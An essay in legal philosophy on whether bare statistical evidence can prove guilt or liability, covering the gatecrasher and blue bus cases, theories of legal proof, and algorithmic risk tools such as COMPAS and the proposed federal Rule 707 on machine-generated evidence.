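Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. Following the philosopher David Lewis, she thinks that knowing something means being able to rule out every relevant possibility in which it is false, and that which possibilities are relevant depends partly on the stakes. The legal scholar Emad Atiq, reviewing her argument for Jotwell in 2023, describes a version of the gatecrasher case in which 25 people attend a sports event and only one bought a ticket. Each is 96% likely to be a gatecrasher, but the jury has to take seriously the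 possibility that the defendant is the one who paid. Testimony from someone who saw him sneak in could rule out that possibility, but the 96% figure cannot.

In civil cases, Moss requires only knowledge that the defendant is probably liable. Courts have sometimes held companies liable for defective goods on market share alone. Moss attributes this to the lower stakes, since making an innocent company pay seems less bad than convicting an innocent person. Her reasoning might therefore allow a verdict against the Blue Bus Company.

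Moss also relies on the rule of consideration, a moral norm under which we often have a duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalization. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, objects that her account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule. The account needs the rule because jurors who had no such duty might come to know that a defendant was guilty simply by never thinking about his innocence. But the duty may make the knowledge requirement unnecessary, since it could be a reason to acquit regardless of what legal proof requires.

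Another difficulty for Moss is that if proof requires knowledge, no innocent person's guilt has ever been proved beyond reasonable doubt, however strong the evidence, because nobody can know something false. She largely accepts this. Ho (2025) asks why proof should require so much, and develops an account based on belief. Atiq suggests requiring only as much confidence as the moral stakes demand, which is close to Bolinger's practical adequacy. But for Atiq it makes no difference whether the evidence is statistical, so a large enough crowd of gatecrashers would justify a conviction. Bolinger thinks the type of evidence can itself raise the stakes, so she need not accept that strong enough statistics on race would justify one too.

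In her 2018 review, Gardiner favors a condition like Smith's but criticizes his definition. By that definition, even a fact about polar bears' paws supports the claim that grass is green, because grass is normally green whatever else is true. In *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, she sets out a case for requiring knowledge. Her 2019 article *The Reasonable and the Relevant* instead requires evidence to eliminate the relevant alternatives to guilt. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, describes this approach as allowing jurors to dismiss some alternatives for violating our expectations of what social life is like.

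At the rodeo, the possibility that the man bought a ticket is plainly relevant, and the count does not rule it out. An elaborate plot by the steward would be too far-fetched to matter. An honest mistake is harder to classify. If a court knows that its witness is wrong one time in five, a mistake by her is no more far-fetched than a grey bus on a route where one bus in five is grey. Bolinger does not have to classify these possibilities, because she weighs them instead of ruling them out.

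The theories differ on whether a bare statistic could ever be enough:

| Theory | What a bare statistic lacks | When it could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | A causal link with the deed | When the figures themselves have such a link, as in the hiring case |
| Enoch and colleagues | Sensitivity to whether the defendant did it | When using it would not weaken incentives to obey the law |
| Smith | Normic support | Never |
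| Moss | The ability to rule out that the defendant is an exception | When the stakes are low enough to ignore that possibility |
| Gardiner (2019) | The ability to eliminate relevant alternatives | When the remaining alternatives are too remote to matter |

### Bolinger's factors applied to the two cases

Bolinger's chapter analyzes the prison yard case but not the blue bus or gatecrasher cases, so applying her criteria to these two extends her account.

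The spectators at the rodeo chose to attend, and the group breaks up at the end of the day, so an innocent spectator has only a weak complaint about the group-based risk that concerns Bolinger. He can still object that he was entitled to be there and did nothing to suggest that he had sneaked in. But if the suit is only about the price of a ticket, a mistake costs him little. By the formula used for the prison yard, 99% would be too low only if wrongly finding against an innocent spectator were more than 99 times as bad as rightly finding against a gatecrasher is good.

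If the organizers won such a suit against all 1,000 spectators, they would collect from ten people who had already paid. If 1,000 verdicts relied instead on stewards who are right 90% of the time, about 100 would be wrong. Bolinger's account therefore seems to favor the organizers, unless their estimate lacks resilience. But ordinary evidence of innocence would weaken a case based on a steward's word more than it would weaken theirs.

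The bus company faces the risk repeatedly. Suppose unidentified buses cause 100 accidents, each doing $10,000 of damage, and both companies' drivers are equally careful. If courts decide every case by market share, the Blue Bus Company will pay the whole $1 million, although it caused only about $800,000 of the damage, and its rival will pay nothing. The company's complaint is limited, because it has no race or religion to give up and can insure itself against the cost or pass it on in fares.

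Resilience alone cannot explain why so many people accept the witness and reject the market share as grounds for holding the Blue Bus Company liable. The witness's testimony does make the case more resilient against discoveries about the traffic. If the company turns out to run only 30% of the buses at the hour of the accident, the probability that it was responsible falls from 80% to about 63% with her testimony, and to 30% without it. But if she proves to be color-blind, so that her answer was no better than a guess, the probability in her case falls to 50%, while the probability based on market share is unaffected. Independent evidence, such as a trace of paint, would change both probabilities equally, since both start at 80%.

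### Whether the intuition about the bus should yield

Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that the company should pay in proportion to its market share. He begins with real cases. In the mid-twentieth century, several companies sold DES, a synthetic estrogen meant to prevent miscarriages, without testing it responsibly. It caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it, and decades later the daughters could not show which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court divided liability among the companies by market share. The House of Lords relied on statistics about risk in *Fairchild* (2002), a case about workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers. Lord Bingham thought any injustice to an employer was "heavily outweighed" by the injustice of leaving the workers without redress.

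All those defendants had been negligent, whereas only one of the bus companies was. Ross thinks the argument still applies. If a court dismisses the pedestrian's suit, she bears the whole loss. If it divides her damages 80/20 between the companies, the innocent company bears either 20% or 80% of them, which is less than the whole. Over many accidents, each company pays for roughly the harm it causes if their safety standards are similar. Ross adds that companies could easily fit trackers to their buses, so it is reasonable for them to bear the cost when nobody can tell whose bus it was. This weakens the appeal to resilience, since the company could have kept the records that might overturn the estimate.

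In a single case, Ross's measure favors making the Blue Bus Company pay everything, which puts an average of 20% of the loss on the wrong company, over dividing the damages, which puts 32% there. Dividing the damages does better over a run of accidents, because each company's overpayments and underpayments tend to cancel out. Ross's strongest argument is therefore for a policy of proportional liability, which people can accept even if they refuse to make the company pay in full.

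The intuition also seems to depend on how high the probability is. Ross imagines a route where one company runs the only regular service and 1 bus in 10,000 belongs to a private individual. He finds the case for liability stronger there, and cites a 1996 experiment by Edward Wright and colleagues in which jurors' reluctance largely disappeared at probabilities of 99.9%. A share of 99.99% is no more causally linked to the accident than a share of 80%, and no more sensitive. The experiment therefore counts against theories on which a bare statistic always lacks something essential, and fits the view that the threshold depends on how serious an error would be.

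### A right to security

Adams explains the reluctance to rely on statistics alone by appealing to what the state owes a defendant. A tenant whose landlord neglects the smoke detectors is insecure even if there is never a fire. Similarly, you are secure only if other people are disposed to avoid wrongfully harming you and would remain so if circumstances changed. A trial puts a defendant's basic interests at risk, so the state needs procedures that guard against harming the innocent. Adams argues that relying only on statistics to identify the defendant as the culprit violates his right to security.

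Adams cites Bolinger's earlier paper on racial generalizations when discussing the harm of repeated, patterned risks. But the protection Bolinger describes varies with the group, whereas in Adams's account every defendant has a right to security, including a spectator at a rodeo. This right explains less about which statistics are objectionable than Bolinger's account does. Adams concedes that it provides no independent criterion, that the public also has a right to security, and that courts may accept DNA evidence simply because society now tolerates the risk.

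Adams also holds that courts may use statistics to apportion harm among defendants once other evidence has shown that they are culpable. This would explain *Sindell* while still protecting the bus company. One of Thomson's cases suggests that culpability matters less in criminal law. Tice fires 95 pellets at Summers, and Simonson, acting independently, fires 5. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. Both men are guilty of attempted murder, and the fatal pellet was 95% likely to be Tice's. Yet Thomson expects us to be at least as uneasy about convicting him of murder as about holding the taxi company liable. By Bolinger's criteria, Tice would have a weak complaint, because he could easily have avoided shooting at Summers.

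## Algorithmic risk scores: what the account implies for evidence produced by software

Bolinger's chapter does not discuss algorithms, but she wrote about them in the same year under her present name. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) asks whether police and courts may use software that predicts who will break the law. An early version of this method, developed in Chicago in 1933, sorted prisoners into nine groups by facts such as marital status, work history and conduct in prison. It gave parole boards the rate at which past members of each group were later rearrested.

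Most criticism of algorithmic tools concerns bad data or biased errors. Jorgensen sets these problems aside because they mostly come from using the tools badly. However well a developer cleans the data, the tool still relies on an actuarial inference. Its score for a defendant is the rate of some outcome among people in a database who resemble him in the chosen respects, so it depends on what other people did. He is in much the same position as Alex in the prison yard, except that the software uses a narrower group.

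### The right to be treated as an individual

Judges and philosophers often object that inferences from risk scores violate a right to be treated as an individual, but it is unclear what this right protects. It can't simply be a right to a decision tailored to one's own features, because a tool with dozens of variables tailors decisions more closely than a fixed sentencing range does. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks the state must presume that each citizen is harmless until his own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen agrees with much of this, but a conviction defeats the presumption, so the presumption can't explain what is wrong with using risk scores in sentencing.

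Jorgensen proposes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. Crimes by some members of a group don't weaken the other members' claim against bearing extra burdens. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and it can't do so merely by showing that they reduce crime on average. The right applies to more than algorithms. She thinks cash bail violates it, because bail is typically $10,000 and people who can't pay and so stay in jail have a median income of about $15,000 a year.

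From this she derives three conditions on any factor that police or courts use as a predictor:

- **Control.** People must be able to change or avoid the factor deliberately, and law-abiding people must have a real chance of doing so. This excludes race and gender, and also things like a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighborhood.
- **Transparency.** People must be able to find out that the factor counts and roughly how, so that they can act on this knowledge and press for reform.
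- **Burdens.** If using the factor imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

One objection to transparency is that offenders who know what the software looks for will hide the signs and carry on offending. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the sign is loosely connected with crime and easy to drop. If police openly watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, a bomber who avoids buying it also makes his bomb harder to build. And if the connection is loose, the state has little justification for burdening the innocent people who show the sign.

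Much of this carries over from the chapter. The article cites the chapter on resilience and holds that statistics alone cannot make confidence resilient enough to justify harming someone. Its control condition also resembles the chapter's questions about whether people can avoid belonging to a group and whether they are entitled to belong to it. But the article turns the answers into requirements that a gain in overall efficiency cannot override, while in the chapter they only raise or lower the stakes.

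Publicity also plays different roles in the chapter and the article. In the chapter, it spreads the harm of an unfair rule to people who never stand trial. The article requires publicity because it lets people avoid the burden. These claims are compatible because knowing about a predictor helps only people who can act on that knowledge.

### COMPAS

The best-known risk tool is COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) developed in 2002. Courts in Wisconsin, Michigan and several other US states have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years, using up to 137 features of their file.

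The accuracy figures that Jorgensen cites date from 2016 to 2018. Northpointe's own evaluation found that about 68% of the predictions were correct. Julia Angwin and colleagues audited its scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They found that 61% of its high-risk predictions were correct, but only 20% of the people it rated as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported these rates in 2018:

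| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 40.4% | 25.4% |
| Rated lower risk, among those with a new arrest | 30.9% | 47.9% |

COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes tended to harm Black defendants and favor white ones. Dressel and Farid also gave seven facts about each defendant to people with no training, who did slightly better than COMPAS overall. A formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did at least as well. All these figures measure new arrests, not new crimes, so the tools partly predict where police make arrests.

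COMPAS appears to fail all three of Jorgensen's conditions. Defendants cannot control their age, and many of the other features track poverty. Northpointe kept the model secret. Longer detention gives a defendant who would not have reoffended no benefit that outweighs his loss of liberty. Jorgensen concludes that the right rules out the most common uses of such tools in bail decisions.

Prior convictions are a harder case, and Jorgensen does not list them among the excluded factors. Someone who commits a crime could have avoided the resulting record and can know that courts will hold it against him. A simple tool that counted convictions might therefore meet the control condition if police and courts enforced the law evenly. She doubts that they do, and warns that arrest and conviction data preserve the effects of past bias.

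She is also wary of using scores only to help people, for instance by waiving bail for those at low risk, because the benefits would go mainly to defendants without signs of disadvantage. Once only marginalized groups bore the remaining burdens, it would be harder to win support for further reform.

### Street crime, white-collar crime and opaque models

Jorgensen is most skeptical about predicting street crime. She argues that a single offense usually either is very hard to predict, as with homicide, or does fairly minor harm that money can repair, as with car theft, but a false prediction can seriously harm an innocent person. The best predictors are also measures of disadvantage, such as unemployment and insecure housing. It is unclear whether a tool without any of these measures would predict well enough to be worth using.

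Bolinger finds algorithmic risk scores more promising for white-collar crime. Fraud and wage theft are more predictable and have more victims per offense. The people who commit them tend to be well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them and does not add to existing disadvantage. This argument supports audits better than it supports verdicts. An innocent banker can put up with an inspection, but a false conviction could ruin him, and his wealth does not give a court a better reason to convict him on a statistic.

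Jorgensen thinks the usual worry about opaque models, that nobody can explain their predictions, is largely irrelevant because complex models had not reliably predicted outcomes such as arrests better than simple rules. She was judging the tools available in 2021, and better models could overturn that judgment. Her other objection, which applies however well the models perform, is that a system that finds surprising correlations in past data can cast suspicion on people for behavior that seemed harmless at the time. They had no chance to avoid the factor, so the system works like a retroactive law.

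### Predicting conduct and proving a past act

Unlike a verdict, which concerns past conduct, a risk score predicts what someone will do. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, examine one American case of each kind.

Eric Loomis was accused of taking part in a drive-by shooting but admitted only two lesser charges. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because the COMPAS software rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that the score described people like him and that he had a right to an individualized sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted his description of the score but upheld the sentence, because the judge had also relied on information about Loomis himself.

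Schmidt and her co-authors argue that bare statistics are as poor a basis for a harsher sentence as for a conviction. They apply Smith's test of normic support, under which evidence supports a conclusion only if an error would call for explanation. If a man with a high risk score never offends again, that needs no explanation. But suppose his mother, who knows him well, says that for years he has been taking harder and harder drugs and getting into more and more trouble with the law. If he then stopped offending, we would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship.

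This shows that predictions can pass Smith's test, but not that courts should prefer those that do. A mother's forecast also relies on a generalization about how such spirals end, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that individualized forecasts may still be unreliable. They cite Jorgensen in support, but her conditions are less strict than theirs. She would allow a purely statistical score if it used only factors people could know about and control, and distributed any unavoidable burdens fairly.

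The other case concerns a 1977 murder. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 after a cold hit, and only DNA connected him to the crime. The first laboratory to analyze the trace estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match it by chance. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. According to the news report that Schmidt and her co-authors cite, Chubbs pleaded no contest, so no jury decided whether the DNA evidence was enough to convict him.

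To turn the figure into a probability of guilt, they assume that the culprit was equally likely to be any of about 800,000 Black men and boys in California. The odds that Chubbs left the DNA are then

1.62 × 10¹⁸ / 800,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹² to 1.

On the same assumption, the laboratory's estimate gives odds of 1 to 80, or a probability of about 1%. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the program's figure is right, and its code was a trade secret. Schmidt and her co-authors note the discrepancy but assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele was correct.

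One proposal reconciles Smith's test with convictions based on a cold hit by treating the verdict as an inference to the best explanation. If Chubbs left the DNA, that one fact explains both the trace and the match. Otherwise, a stranger must have left it and happened to have the same profile. On this proposal, evidence always normically supports its best explanation, so the DNA evidence passes the test.

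They limit this argument to extreme probabilities. If the chance that the defendant left the DNA were only 95%, a coincidental match would be unremarkable, and the evidence would fail. But then the argument seems to depend mostly on the size of the number, and they do not say how large it has to be. Someone who thinks courts need a very high probability before relying on DNA alone would reach the same verdicts.

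Bolinger does not discuss *Chubbs*, but her criteria suggest a different approach to such cases. People who share a DNA profile are not a stable social group, so chance matches do not usually burden the same people repeatedly. However, Schmidt and her co-authors note that Black men are greatly overrepresented in American DNA databases. If police search the same databases repeatedly, the risk of a false match falls disproportionately on Black men. This complaint would be serious if the probability of a chance match were one in 10,000, but negligible if it were one in quintillions, provided that figure could be trusted.

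### The case for algorithmic decisions

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, defends the opposite view. He starts from the modest claim that we always have some reason to want accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh that reason, so it counts in an algorithm's favor if it would make courts more accurate. Anyone who rejects algorithms in principle has to explain why showing that something is true of many people just like the defendant is so different from showing that it is true of him.

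He doubts that the difference lies in the reasoning. One judge might deny bail because of a risk score based on the defendant's age, sex and alleged offense, and another because of the defendant's demeanor, drug use and lack of a steady job. Both decisions rely on generalizations, but only those behind the score have been tested against data.

Chiao also argues that we should judge a method by its results over many cases. He considers the rule "believe that anyone who was in the yard is guilty" in the version of the prison yard case where 99 of the 100 prisoners are guilty. Applied to the prisoners alone, the rule identifies all the guilty but clears nobody, so its specificity, the share of innocent people it clears, is zero.

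He then supposes that the police had reason to suspect the whole town, which adds 9,900 innocent people. The rule clears all of them and wrongly accuses one prisoner, so its specificity is

9,900 / 9,901 ≈ 0.9999.

(Chiao gives 0.99.) The rule now seems almost perfect, but the prisoners' position is the same, because the rule still accuses 100 people, of whom 99 are guilty. Chiao himself says that a rule does not become acceptable just because it clears people whom nobody suspected. Counting those people gives an innocent prisoner no better reason to accept his conviction. It does show that specificity depends on whom we count, which is a reason for caution about accuracy figures for any algorithm.

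Chiao's comparison of outcomes is more persuasive. Convicting all 100 prisoners would punish one innocent man, whereas acquitting them all would free 99 guilty ones. Which is worse depends on how bad each error is, as it does for Bolinger. But Chiao finds it mysterious why a false conviction would wrong someone more because it was based on statistics. Bolinger's answer is that the errors may keep falling on the same group. Chiao does not discuss her work. Bolinger could accept that accuracy always counts and still hold that fairness sometimes matters more.

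Chiao points out that demanding individualized evidence can hurt disadvantaged people. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death row prisoner offered statistics showing that Georgia was far more likely to execute people who had killed white victims. The US Supreme Court assumed the figures were sound but rejected his claim because they did not show that anyone had discriminated against him personally. Bolinger's reasons for excluding statistics do not seem to support that decision, because McCleskey was not asking the court to hold anyone's group membership against them.

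Chiao also notes that some legal questions are about probability. A bail court has to decide whether the accused poses a high risk of fleeing or offending, not whether he will do so. Bolinger's account constrains what a court may settle, and a judge who adjusts bail to a 30% risk has not settled that the defendant will offend. The constraint therefore does not obviously apply to that prediction, but Bolinger's concern about who bears the errors still does.

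### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a different test. They compare an algorithm that sends police patrols to places with high recorded crime with one that sends them wherever evenly spaced cameras detect a crime. Both would send more patrols to minority neighborhoods and burden innocent residents, but the camera-based algorithm seems less unfair.

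Their explanation is that the crime records predict future crime only because of past injustice. Discriminatory lending and segregation deprived some neighborhoods of investment, which led to concentrated poverty and then to crime. To apply the test, we identify what makes the evidence informative, imagine a similar society without any unjust part of that mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative. A camera would still record offenders in a just society. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station would also still predict pickpocketing there, because crowds attract thieves.

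If evidence fails the test, that is a reason for caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but it can be an extra reason to use the evidence to help them, for example by improving street lighting. Loi and colleagues think COMPAS fails because it relies on factors such as prior arrests, address and employment. A tool that considered only the seriousness of the current offense, credible threats and any stated intention to flee could pass.

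Loi and his co-authors do not discuss Jorgensen's article, but her conditions and their test both count against using someone's neighborhood to justify harsher treatment. The two approaches differ on other factors. Loi and his co-authors imagine a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate. If the link is biological, it would survive in a just society and pass their test. The tool would still fail Jorgensen's control condition, because people don't choose their hormone levels. Prior convictions might meet her condition but fail their test, since they could well lose their predictive value in a society without unjust pressures to offend.

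Nobody has observed such a society, which makes the test speculative. Loi and his co-authors reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that we can be confident eyewitnesses would still see and report crimes. This reply works for clear cases but helps little with convictions, where they are unsure of the answer themselves. The test also gives no reason to reject the original prison yard figure, which would be just as informative in a just society. It identifies one way statistics can be unfair, while Bolinger's account also covers burdens with no unjust history.

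### Rules on reliability

American rule-makers have focused on whether machine output is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has been working on a proposed Rule 707. Expert witnesses must already show that their methods are reliable, but a party might avoid that requirement by presenting software output without an expert. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

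The proposed rule would apply the standards for expert testimony to such output. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet. Its new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. The law firm Proskauer reports that in June the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study. A symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving toward shelving the project.

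Neither Bolinger's chapter nor Jorgensen's article discusses Rule 707, but both imply that reliability is only part of what a court should require. A tool could use sound data and methods, and most of its errors could still fall on people who cannot leave the group it penalizes. The draft's notice requirement would not meet Jorgensen's transparency condition, because defendants would receive notice shortly before trial, too late to change what the software counts against them. The draft also covers only evidence at trial, whereas courts mostly use tools like COMPAS to decide bail, sentences and parole.
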